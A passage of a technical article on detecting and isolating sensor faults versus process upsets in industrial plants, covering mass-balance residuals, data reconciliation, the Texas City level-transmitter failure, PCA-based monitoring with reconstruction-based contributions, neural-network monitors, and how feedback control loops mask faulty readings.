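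The allowance comes from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a residual is if a fault has occurred with how probable it is if none has. For noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, and a fault that shifts the average residual by μ, the logarithm of the ratio is

(μ / σ²) × (*r* − μ/2).

Adding up these logarithms is therefore the same, apart from a constant factor, as subtracting half the expected offset from each residual and summing the results. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* defines the method in this general form and notes that it is optimal under Lorden's criterion, which seeks the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms.

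That calculation requires knowing the size of the fault in advance. Willsky and Jones's generalised likelihood-ratio test, which uses the innovations of a Kalman filter, instead tries many possible starting times and fits the most likely size for each. *GLR Tests for Fault Detection over Sliding Data Windows* (Törnqvist, Gustafsson and Klein, 2005) restricts the search to a window of recent data. The test can also compare kinds of fault when they affect the innovations differently. A sudden bias in the level sensor produces a large innovation that fades, while a flow-meter error produces a small one that builds up and stays. But a level sensor that drifts upward by 10 centimetres an hour has exactly the same effect as an inflow meter reading 1 cubic metre an hour low, so no test on this residual alone can separate them.

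### Four explanations for one imbalance

Suppose the level reading rises by 0.1 metres an hour while both flow meters read 20 cubic metres an hour. An operator has switched the level controller to manual, since a working controller can hide such evidence. The level reading implies that the tank is gaining 1 cubic metre an hour, and the flow meters imply that it is gaining nothing. At least four causes would produce this residual:

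- The level sensor is drifting, and the water is at a steady level.
- The inflow meter reads 1 cubic metre an hour low, so 21 are entering.
- The outflow meter reads 1 cubic metre an hour high, so only 19 are leaving.
- Another cubic metre an hour is entering where there is no meter, perhaps through a leaking valve from a neighbouring line.

In three of the four cases, the water is rising and would reach the rim in 20 hours. An agent that compared one odd level reading with two flow meters that agree might well blame the level sensor. Two of the three cases with rising water are also sensor faults, but in instruments whose readings look steady.

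A second level gauge that works on a different principle helps narrow the choice, as does an estimate of the outflow from the outlet valve's measured position and the pressure drop across it. These add two residuals, one comparing the two level gauges and the other comparing the outflow meter with the valve estimate. The table gives all three residuals in cubic metres an hour and includes faults in the new instruments.

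| Cause | Mass balance | First gauge minus second | Outflow meter minus valve estimate | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level gauge drifts up | 1 | 1 | 0 | Steady |
| Outflow meter reads high | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rising |
| Inflow meter reads low | 1 | 0 | 0 | Rising |
| Unmetered inflow | 1 | 0 | 0 | Rising |
| Second level gauge drifts up | 0 | −1 | 0 | Steady |
| Valve estimate is too low | 0 | 0 | 1 | Steady |

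Level drift and the outflow-meter error now each have a distinct pattern. The inflow-meter error and the unmetered inflow still match in every column. More sophisticated software could not tell them apart, because all five readings are the same in both cases, but another measurement could. If the supply tank is losing 21 cubic metres an hour, the inflow meter is wrong, and if it is losing 20, water is coming from somewhere else.

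The distinction may not matter much for the next few hours, since in either case somebody has to reduce the inflow or open the outlet further. It matters more when choosing the repair. A miscalibrated meter needs a technician, whereas water leaking into a tank of concentrated caustic can release enough heat to be dangerous.

### When two causes can be told apart

The table illustrates a general condition, which engineers call isolability. Write the residuals as a vector **r**. A cause of size *f* produces

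**r** = **g** *f*,

where **g** is that cause's row in the table. Nobody knows the size of a fault beforehand, so only the direction of **g** can identify it. Two single causes are separable only if neither row is a multiple of the other. The inflow-meter error and the unmetered inflow both have the row (1, 0, 0), and so fail the condition.

Identifying faults that vary with time requires a stricter condition. Chow shows that when a residual combines readings from several instants, a single failure may move the residual vector around a plane or a larger subspace instead of along a line. The residuals can then identify the failure if no candidate's subspace lies inside another's. Noise also blurs the directions, and Sharifi calculates how large a fault in each sensor must be before it stands out from the noise. Sharifi's method can also derive the directions from past data by principal component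 analysis.

Counting the instruments is a quick way to check whether a problem can be detected and identified. In the tank, the inflow and outflow determine how fast the level changes, so only two quantities are independent. Three instruments leave one spare relation, which is enough to detect a problem but not to identify it. Five instruments leave three spare relations, matching the number of residuals in the table.

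A simpler procedure, which Chow calls a generalised voting scheme, uses only whether each relation holds. It treats every instrument in a relation that holds as working, and identifies the faulty component as the one that all the violated relations share. The procedure assumes that only one component has failed.

On the tank, this logic can produce a false report of a sensor fault during a real upset. If there is an unmetered inflow, the level gauges still agree, which rules out a fault in either one. The outflow meter also agrees with the valve estimate, which rules out both of those. That leaves only the inflow meter, which is working correctly. The error occurs because the list of possible causes includes only instruments. A diagnostic program also needs to include leaks, blockages and other upsets, and it has to report both a sensor fault and an upset as possible causes when they have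 the same pattern.

Deciding too early can also lead a program to identify the wrong faulty component. In one of Chow's examples, a sensor failure violates one relation a time step before it violates another. A program that decided after the first step would attribute the failure to an actuator, but after one more step it would identify the sensor.

A bank of observers applies the same idea to predictions by running several observers in parallel, each leaving out a different instrument. If the first level gauge fails, every observer that uses it develops residuals, while the one that leaves it out does not. This pattern identifies the faulty gauge, and the observer without residuals supplies a replacement estimate of the level. But an observer that leaves out the inflow meter must treat the inflow as unknown, so it shows no residual either when the meter is wrong or when water is leaking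 in. Beard's filters, which Jones developed further, use one observer instead of a bank. Engineers choose its correction term so that each actuator failure pushes the innovations in a single direction and each sensor failure keeps them within a plane.

### Data reconciliation

Chemical plants often use an imbalance to correct their readings as well as to find faults. Data reconciliation adjusts all the measurements so that they satisfy the balance exactly, and it adjusts the less certain ones more. Formally, it chooses the adjustments *a* that minimise

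Σ (*a* / σ)²

while making the balance close, where σ is each measurement's usual error.

In the tank example with the original three instruments, suppose each flow meter has a usual error of 0.2 cubic metres an hour. The level reading has an error of 1 centimetre over an hour, equivalent to 0.1 cubic metres an hour. To make the values balance, reconciliation raises the inflow from 20 to 20.44, lowers the outflow to 19.56 and lowers the filling rate from 1 to 0.89.

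The adjustments are also misleading if one instrument has a large error. If the inflow meter is reading 1 cubic metre an hour low, the true flows are 21 and 20, and the procedure has corrected only part of the inflow error while making an accurate outflow reading wrong. Engineers therefore test the imbalance before they accept the adjustments. The combined usual error is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.3, so an imbalance of 1 is 3.3 times the usual size. Random error would produce an imbalance that large less than once in a thousand hours. Engineers then remove a suspect measurement and reconcile the rest, but with a single balance, removing any one of the three measurements makes the other two fit perfectly.

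An unmetered inflow causes a worse problem. The procedure assumes that the balance equation is complete, so it treats the extra water as measurement error and spreads it across three healthy instruments. An agent that receives only reconciled values sees a slightly slower rise and no sign that the readings disagree. The agent should also get the raw readings and the size of the imbalance.

### The balance at Texas City

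On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance and overfilled it. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traced the disaster to failures at all levels of the company. It also reports that a level transmitter showed a normal, slowly falling level while the tower filled.

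The tower was 52 metres tall, but the transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. It measured the buoyant force on a submerged body, which depends on the density of the liquid. Nobody had updated the technicians' calibration sheet since 1975, when the tower served a different process, and the sheet was kept in an engineer's office. Once the liquid covered the whole body, further filling could not raise the reading. The furnace then heated the liquid, making it less dense, and the reading fell. The CSB calculated that the submerged transmitter would read 78% at about 150 °C, which is what it showed shortly before the overflow.

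| Time | Transmitter reading | Height the reading implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Feed resumed at 9:51 with the outlet valve closed. At 10:10, instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. The outflow reading was also false, and the CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving. Heavy liquid did not start to flow out until 12:59.

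A simple balance would have shown that the level reading was wrong, even with the false outflow figure. The tower was 3.8 metres in diameter, so an inflow of 20,000 barrels a day, or about 132 cubic metres an hour, would raise the liquid by nearly 12 metres an hour. Subtracting the false outflow still leaves about 9 metres an hour. At that rate the level would cross the transmitter's span in ten minutes, yet the reading declined for three hours. This rough calculation ignores the trays inside the tower and the expansion of the liquid, but starting from 4 metres at 9:51 with no outflow, it gives just over 20 metres at 11:16, in line with the investigators' reconstruction.

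Nobody made the calculation during the startup. According to the CSB, the control system showed the flow in and the flow out on separate screens and did not compute a balance. The startup procedure did not require one either. Britain's safety regulator had recommended balance summaries on such displays after a refinery explosion at Milford Haven in 1994. The operator at Texas City expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the falling reading looked right. A separate high-level alarm that should have sounded was broken, and its silence seemed to confirm that the level had gone down. The sight glass might have shown the true level, but it had been too dirty to read for years.

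The balance residual would have shown early in the startup that the level reading could not be trusted, even though it looked normal. Checks that wait for an alarming reading would have helped little, because the transmitter's high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 that morning and operators routinely filled the tower past that alarm's level. However, the balance alone would not have proved that the level transmitter was at fault, because a feed meter reading far too high would have produced the same kind of residual. The voting scheme assumes a single failure, but here the level and outflow readings were both wrong, an alarm was dead, and the closed valve was a real upset.

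### Model error, unknown flows and missing sensors

Texas City also shows how a simple balance can fail. By 13:04, liquid was leaving at 27,500 barrels a day and entering at about 20,500. A balance that assumed constant density would have predicted that the level would fall by about 4 metres an hour. Instead, the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding and filling with vapour bubbles, and ten minutes later it spilled out of the top. A model that included temperature could have allowed for some of this expansion, but the bubbles would have been much harder to predict.

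Some physical relations are more dependable than others, and Chow describes earlier work on aircraft sensors that used this difference. The laws of motion relate velocity and acceleration exactly. The aerodynamic forces on the aircraft also relate them, but engineers know those forces only from experiments and less accurately. A residual based on the laws of motion is therefore less likely to react to model errors. Chow turned this into a design rule, choosing the relations that perform best under the worst combination of noise and model error. In the tank, conservation of water is the dependable relation, while the valve estimate changes as the valve wears or the liquid thickens.

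Thresholds have to allow for whatever error remains. With the meter errors in the reconciliation example, a cautious threshold of three times the combined error would be 0.9 cubic metres an hour. A smaller leak would usually pass an hourly check, even though it could raise the water by nearly 9 centimetres an hour. Averaging over longer periods reduces random noise but not a constant error in a meter. The slow level drift of 5 centimetres a day from the first section is equivalent to only 0.02 cubic metres an hour, so the mass balance is very unlikely to detect it. The balance is better suited to fast errors. For slow ones like this drift, a second level gauge works better because it would show a difference of 5 centimetres after one day.

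Designers can make a residual insensitive to an unmetered flow by treating the net inflow as unknown. This prevents false reports of a meter fault when a leak or a change in an unmeasured stream upsets the balance. But it also makes the residual insensitive to any meter error that has the same effect as the unknown flow. Telling the two apart requires an additional measurement.

Adding the right measurement often costs little compared with the equipment it protects. At Texas City, the faulty transmitter was the tower's only working indication of level. A pair of pressure sensors, one at the bottom and one at the top, would have measured the weight of the liquid between them. With 48 metres of hydrocarbon in the tower, the pressures would have differed by roughly 280 kilopascals, compared with about 14 kilopascals for the 2.4 metres shown on the screen. The density error that distorted the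 transmitter's reading would have changed the 280-kilopascal difference by perhaps a third.

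## Comparing readings with past correlations

A balance needs an equation, and nobody has written one for many parts of a plant. For example, the motor on the tank's outlet pump draws more current as the flow rises, but the exact relation depends on wear, pipework and the liquid. Past data can replace the equation. If current and flow have risen and fallen together for a year, a change in only one of them is worth investigating.

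### Learning the normal pattern

Suppose the pump runs at variable speed. Over a year of normal operation, the outflow averages 20 cubic metres an hour with a standard deviation of 2, and the motor current averages 10 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.5. Engineers scale each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a flow of 23 becomes 1.5. Call the scaled flow *z*₁ and the scaled current *z*₂, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. On a graph of *z*₁ against *z*₂, the year's readings form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal.

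Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Engineers keep the leading directions, called principal components, as a model of normal behaviour and treat the rest as noise. In this example, the leading direction runs along the diagonal and has a variance of 1.9, while the variance across the diagonal is 0.1.

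The T² statistic measures unusual movement within the normal pattern. The squared prediction error, or SPE (some papers call it Q), measures a break in the pattern:

T² = Σ *t*² / λ

SPE = Σ (*z* − *ẑ*)²

Here *t* is the position along a component that the model keeps, λ is that component's normal variance, and *ẑ* is the nearest set of readings that fits the pattern exactly. With one component for the pump, these become

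T² = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / 3.8

SPE = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)² / 2.

Each statistic needs an alarm limit. If healthy readings follow a normal distribution, about 1% of them will exceed a T² limit of 6.6. For the SPE, Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, use the limit *g* χ²(*h*), a scaled chi-squared value with *h* degrees of freedom, where *g* = θ₂/θ₁ and *h* = θ₁²/θ₂. Here θ₁ is the sum of the variances that the model discards, and θ₂ is the sum of their squares. For the pump, this gives an SPE limit of 0.66.

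| Flow (m³/h) | Current (A) | T² (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 0.66) | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Normal operation |
| 26 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 0 | Pump running unusually fast |
| 23 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Flow meter reads 3 too high |
| 20 | 10.75 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Bearing starting to seize, or current sensor reading high |
| 32 | 10 | 9.5 | 18 | Flow meter reads 12 too high |

In the third row, a flow of 23 and a current of 10 are each ordinary but unusual together, so limits on the separate readings would miss the problem.

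### Why a sensor fault tends to break the pattern

When the pump speeds up, the flow and the motor current rise together, but an error in the flow meter doesn't affect the current. At the pump's average speed, a flow-meter error of 2.3 cubic metres an hour takes the SPE over its limit, while T² exceeds its limit only at an error of 10. If the meter drifted upward by half a cubic metre an hour each day, the SPE would raise an alarm after about five days and T² after about twenty.

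Alcala and Qin's simulation shows the same difference. They simulated 2,000 random faults in six related sensors, with each fault affecting one sensor. The SPE detected 78.4% of the faults, and T² detected 25.7%.

A real process fault can also break the usual correlation between readings, so a break doesn't prove that a sensor is faulty. A seizing bearing makes the motor draw more current at the same flow, just as a faulty current sensor would make it appear to. In the loss of feed A, one of the standard Tennessee Eastman disturbances, the flow falls while its valve opens wider, so their usual relation fails even though both signals are correct.

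Sensor faults can also preserve the usual correlation between readings. A flow meter frozen at 20 fits that correlation until the pump changes speed, and a faulty input card that raised both readings in their usual proportion would look like a faster pump. A high T² with a normal SPE may mean only that the plant is running at a higher load than usual. Li, Alcala and colleagues note in *Generalized Reconstruction-Based Contributions for Output-Relevant Fault Diagnosis* that many PCA alarms are never followed by worse product quality, because control and recycle loops compensate for the disturbance.

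### Rebuilding each sensor from the rest

It is impossible to tell from the two pump readings alone which one is wrong, because changing either to match the other removes the conflict. A third reading helps identify the faulty one. Suppose a pressure gauge after the pump averages 3 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its reading has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others. One component still describes the normal pattern, and the SPE limit becomes 0.92.

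In *Identification of faulty sensors using principal component analysis*, Dunia, Qin and colleagues (1996) test each sensor by estimating its value from the others. They noted that few earlier methods for finding faulty sensors had allowed for abnormal operation of the plant itself. Their procedure replaces a suspect reading with the model's prediction and repeats the calculation, because the bad reading influenced the first prediction. For example, if the flow reads 23 while the other two readings are average, the first prediction is 21, the next is 20.33, and the predictions settle at 20.

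A formula gives the final value directly. In the form that Lieftucht, Kruger and Irwin (2004), in *Improved Diagnosis of Sensor Faults Using Multivariate Statistics*, present, the rebuilt value of sensor *i* is

*z̃*ᵢ = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ *z*ⱼ / (1 − *c*ᵢᵢ),

where the sum covers every other sensor *j*, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the weight of sensor *j* in the model's prediction of sensor *i*. All the weights here are one third, so the rebuilt flow is simply the average of the scaled current and pressure.

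Dunia and colleagues introduced the sensor validity index to measure how well each replacement restores the pattern. In its simplest form, the index is the SPE after the replacement divided by the SPE before it, so a value near zero indicates that the sensor is faulty. In this example, the SPE before any replacement is 1.5.

| Sensor rebuilt | New value | SPE afterwards | Validity index |
|---|---|---|---|
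| Flow meter | 20 m³/h | 0 | 0 |
| Current sensor | 10.4 A | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Pressure gauge | 3.15 bar | 1.1 | 0.75 |

When nothing is wrong, the index is one very small number divided by another, so noise makes it jump about. Smoothing the index over time reduces false alarms and, according to *Use of Principal Component Analysis for Sensor Fault Identification* (Dunia, Qin and colleagues, 1996), helps identify the type of sensor fault. Heavier smoothing delays the diagnosis, so engineers have to tune how much they smooth.

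The accuracy of the rebuilt flow also depends on the number of components. With none, the rebuilt flow is always the average, 20 cubic metres an hour, and is typically wrong by 2. With one component, the typical error is about 0.8. With all three, any combination of readings fits the model, so it can't be used to rebuild anything. In their 1998 papers, Dunia and Qin chose the number that minimises the variance of the rebuilt value's error, which they called the unreconstructed variance.

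A monitoring program has to recalculate its statistics after it replaces a sensor's reading. The rebuilt flow reading adds no information, so only two readings can disagree, and the SPE limit should fall from 0.92 to 0.66. Lieftucht and colleagues simulated ten sensors and found that T² could stay above its limit after a correct replacement until they recalculated the model. An agent could easily mistake that leftover alarm for a process upset.

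### Directions for sensor faults and upsets

Dunia and Qin then extended the method from sensors to the process. In *Joint diagnosis of process and sensor faults using principal component analysis* (1998), they describe every fault by a direction vector, which gives the proportions in which it moves the readings:

**z** = **z**\* + **ξ** *f*,

where **z**\* is what healthy readings would have been, **ξ** is the direction and *f* the size of the fault. A flow-meter error has the direction (1, 0, 0). An upset usually has several entries that aren't zero. A program slides the readings back along each candidate direction until they are as close as possible to the normal pattern, and the correct direction should reduce the SPE most.

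*A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction* (1998) sets out the conditions under which comparing readings with past correlations works. **ξ̃** is the part of the fault direction that lies outside the normal pattern.

- To be detectable through the SPE, a fault needs a **ξ̃** that isn't zero. A fault that moves all three pump readings in their usual proportion fails this condition.
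- Guaranteed detection also requires sufficient size. If normal noise stays within the SPE limit, a fault is certain to cross it once the length of **ξ̃** *f* exceeds twice the square root of that limit. For the flow meter, this means an error of 4.7 cubic metres an hour. Errors of about half that size may or may not trigger an alarm, depending on the noise.
- To be identifiable, a fault needs a **ξ̃** that points in a different direction from those of the other candidates, the same requirement as for residuals from physical balances.

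Suppose somebody partly closes a valve downstream of the pump. The flow drops to 18 and the current to 9.5 amperes, while the pressure rises to 3.2 bar. In scaled units the readings are (−1, −1, 1), and the SPE is 2.7. Replacing the pressure with 2.8 bar brings the SPE to zero and leaves T² at 1.1, too low to raise an alarm. The program would diagnose a slightly slower pump and a gauge reading 0.4 bar too high, when the pressure really had risen.

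The mistake occurs because (−1, −1, 1) equals a normal slowdown plus a pressure-gauge error of two standard deviations. As with physical balances, the list of candidate explanations has to include upsets, and adding the valve closure would make the two explanations tie. The directions for upsets have to come from physical knowledge or records of past incidents, since normal data don't contain them.

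Some upsets don't change the readings in fixed proportions as they develop. For these, Dunia and Qin's *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction* replaces the single direction with a set of directions. A larger set can explain more kinds of readings, so it also overlaps more easily with other candidates.

### How contributions mislead

A simpler, popular method divides the SPE among the sensors and identifies the one with the largest share as faulty. When the flow meter reads 23 in the three-sensor example, its contribution is 1.0, and the two healthy sensors contribute 0.25 each. Engineers call this effect "smearing", and it occurs because the model predicts every sensor from all of them, so one bad reading also distorts the predictions for the healthy ones.

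Smearing did no harm there because the three sensors had equal weights. Alcala and Qin showed that when weights are unequal, a healthy sensor can make the largest contribution. For example, suppose three sensors have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 in the only direction outside the normal pattern. If the third sensor fails, the first accounts for 64% of the SPE, the second for 25% and the faulty one for 11%. A larger error doesn't change these shares, because all three contributions grow in proportion.

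Their alternative, the reconstruction-based contribution, measures how much the SPE falls when the program rebuilds a sensor's reading. They proved that when one sensor has an error large enough to swamp normal variation, no healthy sensor's contribution can exceed the faulty one's. In their simulation, the method correctly diagnosed 90.9% of the faults that the SPE had detected, up from 78.3%. But a healthy sensor's contribution can still equal the faulty one's. In the example with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, rebuilding any of the three readings reduces the SPE to zero, so the method no longer singles out a healthy sensor but still can't identify the faulty one.

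The guarantee also no longer holds when two sensors fail together. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, found that smearing affected all the main types of contribution, including those based on reconstruction. For two simultaneous faults, plain SPE contributions identified the sensors correctly in at most 7% of cases. Looking for the scaled readings furthest from their averages worked better. Contributions outperformed that check only for small errors in a single sensor.

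This weakness matters for upsets because they often change several readings at once, which the model cannot distinguish from several sensors failing. Liu (2010), in *Fault Detection and Isolation for Multimode Processes with Recursive Principal Component Analysis*, simulated small holes in two of four connected water tanks. Both statistics exceeded their limits, and the reconstruction-based contributions spread over all eight measured levels and flows. Liu calls the case "multiple sensor faults", although the sensors were working and the tanks were leaking.

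### A method for separating sensor faults from upsets

*Integrated Diagnostic Framework for Process and Sensor Faults in Chemical Industry* (Zhang, Luo and Dai, 2021) presents a method designed to distinguish sensor faults from process faults. It uses a form of principal component analysis (PCA) that includes recent past readings and can represent curved relations between variables. Before the PCA, the method cuts each record into pieces that a straight line fits well, which reduces computation, and later merges neighbouring pieces. When a statistic exceeds its limit, the method calculates reconstruction-based contributions and looks for those above the average.

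If only one variable stands out and it is a measurement, the program reports a sensor fault. If several measurements stand out together with a variable that the controller sets, such as a valve position, it reports an upset. The tests covered four cases from the Tennessee Eastman process and three from a simulated plant that removes acid gases from natural gas. The detection rate in the table is the share of samples taken during the fault that exceeded the limit.

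| Case | Detection rate | What stood out | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A flow reading drifts | 79.9% | That reading | Sensor fault |
| Reactor level reading jumps by 50% at intervals | 91.3% | That reading | Sensor fault |
| Feed E flow reading steps up | 100% | That reading | Sensor fault |
| Feed composition changes | 99.2% | Feed A flow and its valve | Upset |
| Natural gas flow reading drifts | 99.2% | That reading | Sensor fault |
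| Absorber pressure reading freezes | 100% | That reading | Sensor fault |
| Heat exchanger inlet warms up | 100% | Three variables | Upset |

All seven diagnoses were correct, but the test was easy. Zhang and colleagues made each sensor fault by altering one variable's data, so no controller could act on the false reading and nothing else in the plant could respond. The rule depends on a sensor fault affecting only one variable, which was always true of faults made this way. Neither upset resembled the seizing bearing, which would make a single measurement stand out and so be misdiagnosed as a sensor fault.

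The method's average detection rate of 97.0% on the built-in Tennessee Eastman disturbances also excludes disturbances 3, 9 and 15, which are notoriously hard to detect. In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz (2003) combined statistics with engineers' knowledge of which variables affect which others, but their method still missed 87%, 89% and 75% of the samples from those three disturbances.

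### Neural networks

Many newer monitors replace PCA with an autoencoder. As *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) explains, this neural network compresses the readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds them, and a large rebuilding error signals trouble. The error serves the same purpose as the SPE, but the network can learn curved patterns. The network can still spread one sensor's error across the others because its predictions also mix all the readings.

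Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, compared the two approaches on measurements from a 12-litre engine with artificial sensor faults. They tested at engine speeds absent from the training data. Their own method replaces a suspect reading and checks whether this improves the prediction of a different sensor's reading. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if both the sensor and the fault type were right.

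| Method | Faulty groups diagnosed | Diagnoses correct | Healthy groups diagnosed as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction | 74.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | 63.1% | 91.8% | 3.0% |
| Replacement test | 77.3% | 92.1% | 6.7% |

The autoencoder diagnosed fewer real faults than PCA but wrongly identified sensors as faulty far less often. Its training produced convergence warnings in 19 of 21 runs, so a better-trained network might perform better. The experiment included no engine malfunctions, so it tested only whether a method could find the faulty sensor when there was one. Dahiya and Gupta point out that a physical change in the engine could cause the same alarms.

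Other recent neural-network methods leave the same gap. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) uses a bank of recurrent networks, each sensitive to faults in one sensor and resistant to faults in the others. It leaves process and actuator faults to future work. *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* (2026) gives less weight to unreliable sensors and reaches 93.6% accuracy on the Tennessee Eastman process, but the known disturbances in that process include no failed instruments.

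Some networks represent the plant as a graph of linked sensors, but the links they learn may not reflect real process physics. A link may exist only because it helps the network reconstruct the data. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* observes that most studies assume, without checking, that the learned links are physical.

The most direct recent measurement is in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026), which tested a system without a neural network. The system combined classical tests such as the CUSUM and Kalman filter with fixed rules for naming the cause. Using one signal from a simulated tank and heated vessel, it named the right cause for 91.2% of the events it detected, but it attributed only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the instrument. When Klymenko added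 a second signal that measured the rate of change independently, the system correctly attributed 198 of 213 drifts, and overall accuracy rose to 99.0%.

Results were worse on recorded industrial signals, where Klymenko injected similar events but had no rate measurement. The system named the right cause for 84.5% of detected events and raised 3.6 false alarms an hour.

### Operating modes missing from the training data

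All these methods define normal from past data, so a healthy plant can look faulty after a change. Suppose technicians replace the outlet pump with a more efficient one that draws 9 amperes at the usual flow and pressure. The SPE jumps to 2.7, and replacing the current reading with a value rebuilt from the old pattern brings the SPE back to zero. The validity index therefore marks a working current sensor as faulty. An agent that accepted this diagnosis would replace a true reading with an estimate of what the old pump would have drawn.

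Dahiya and Gupta's results show that such errors can be concentrated in a few test runs. Their replacement test wrongly diagnosed 169 of 2,520 healthy groups, and all 169 were in two of the 21 runs, both of which held out the same engine speeds. If the groups were spread evenly among the runs, about 70% of the healthy groups in those two were wrongly diagnosed, compared with 6.7% overall. The method checked that speed and torque were close to the training conditions, but the check did not prevent these errors.

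When Dahiya and Gupta introduced unfamiliar faults (stuck readings, errors that varied with load, or faults in two sensors at once), the system still assigned one of its five known fault types in 90.2% to 98.5% of groups. An agent needs a way to report that the readings match nothing in the training data, and a classifier's confidence score may not provide it.

When engineers know that a plant has several normal modes, they can model each one. Liu's four tanks had two modes with different valve settings. The upper tanks held less than 2 centimetres of water in one mode and nearly 5 in the other. A single T² limit around both modes would also include combinations of readings between them, at which the plant never normally ran, so Liu calculated a separate T² for each. Noise can also differ between modes. *Probabilistic Residual Modeling for Sensor-Based Process–Quality Fault Detection in Industrial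 Systems* (Zhang and Bao, 2026) lets the expected spread of the residuals depend on the operating state, because a fixed limit may be too tight in one state and too loose in another.

Retraining on recent data also lets a model adapt to changes such as a new pump, but the model can learn to treat an upset as normal just as easily as a new mode. After Liu updated the model with data from the leaking tanks, the SPE fell back below its limit while water was still escaping. The separate T² for the original mode stayed above its limit because Liu had kept the old definition of normal. Somebody therefore has to confirm from other evidence that the plant is healthy before adding its new data to the model.

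## How feedback and tampering hide faults, and tests that expose them

A sensor fault looks different once a control loop acts on the reading. Suppose the tank's level controller adjusts the outlet valve to keep the reading at 2 metres, and the transmitter suddenly starts reading 0.5 metres low. The reading drops to 1.5 metres, so the controller closes the valve a little and the water rises. Eventually the reading returns to 2 metres, but the water is actually at 2.5 metres.

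### Why the reading returns to normal

Most industrial controllers include integral action, which keeps moving the valve for as long as the reading differs from the setpoint. The valve can settle only when

true level + sensor error = setpoint,

so the true level ends up at 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5 metres. A well-tuned controller only makes the display look healthy sooner. Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer*, simulated the same effect in a device that makes hydrogen by passing a current through water. After they added an error of 2 amperes to the current sensor, the measured current went back to its setpoint and the real current did not.

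Slow drift leaves even less trace. If the transmitter's reading drifts down by 5 centimetres a day, the controller raises the water by the same amount and the screen shows 2.00 metres throughout. The alarm at 3 metres uses the same reading, so it stays silent. After thirty days the water reaches 3.5 metres and the safety system, which has its own sensor, closes the inlet. Operators who have seen a steady 2.00 metres all month might well decide that the trip was false.

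### Where the evidence goes

The fault still affects the valve and the neighbouring instruments. The table assumes that the outlet pump adds pressure equal to 8 metres of water, and that the outflow is proportional to the valve opening and to the square root of the pressure behind the valve. It also includes a small leak, because the loop hides that too.

| Condition | Level reading | True level | Outlet valve | Outflow reading | Pressure at pump inlet |
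|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 50.0% open | 20.0 m³/h | 19.6 kPa |
| Transmitter reads 0.5 m low | 2.0 m | 2.5 m | 48.8% open | 20.0 m³/h | 24.5 kPa |
| Tank leaks 0.5 m³/h | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 48.8% open | 19.5 m³/h | 19.6 kPa |

Without the pressure gauge, the valve position would be the only lasting sign of the sensor fault, so a monitor needs the controllers' outputs as well as the measurements. But the valve position changes by only 1.2 percentage points, which a worn valve could also cause. The flow meters give a larger but temporary sign. While the level recovers, they measure 5 cubic metres more entering than leaving, yet the level reading starts and finishes at 2.0.

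The valve's movement can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. The rule that Zhang, Luo and Dai tested classifies an event as an upset when measurements and a valve position stand out together. In a working loop, a faulty sensor also moves the valve, so the rule could misclassify the fault as an upset.

Some monitors look for the extra controller effort that hides an error. In *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues simulated a loop whose measurement error grew to more than five times the largest setpoint. The gap between setpoint and reading barely changed, but the controller's effort climbed steadily. Their monitor learns how effort and gap normally vary together and raises an alarm when they depart from that relation for long enough. It needs a setpoint that keeps changing, as theirs did every 0.05 seconds,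 so it would learn very little from a tank held at 2 metres all month.

Ait Ziane and colleagues also estimate the sensor error. At a given supply voltage, the ratio of the controller's output to their electrolyser's true current is fixed. If the ratio of the output to the measured current changes, their method attributes the change to sensor error and subtracts that error from the measurement. In simulation, this brought the true current back to its setpoint. But ageing of the electrolyser could change the ratio even if the sensor were accurate, and the simulations did not include that case.

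### Testing the plant on purpose

All these monitors observe the system without acting on it. In *Auxiliary signal design for failure detection in uncertain systems*, Nikoukhah, Campbell and Delebecque call this the passive approach. In the active approach, the detector acts on the system at intervals or at critical times to reveal a hidden failure. Operators have long done this informally. *Diagnosing Feedback Control Problems*, a guide for technicians, explains that every component in a loop affects all the others, so technicians should find the fault by checking the input and output of each step.

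| Test | What it separates | Cost | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the setpoint slightly | A frozen reading from a live one | A period away from the best operating point | The process is near a limit, or nothing limits how far the controller can move the valve |
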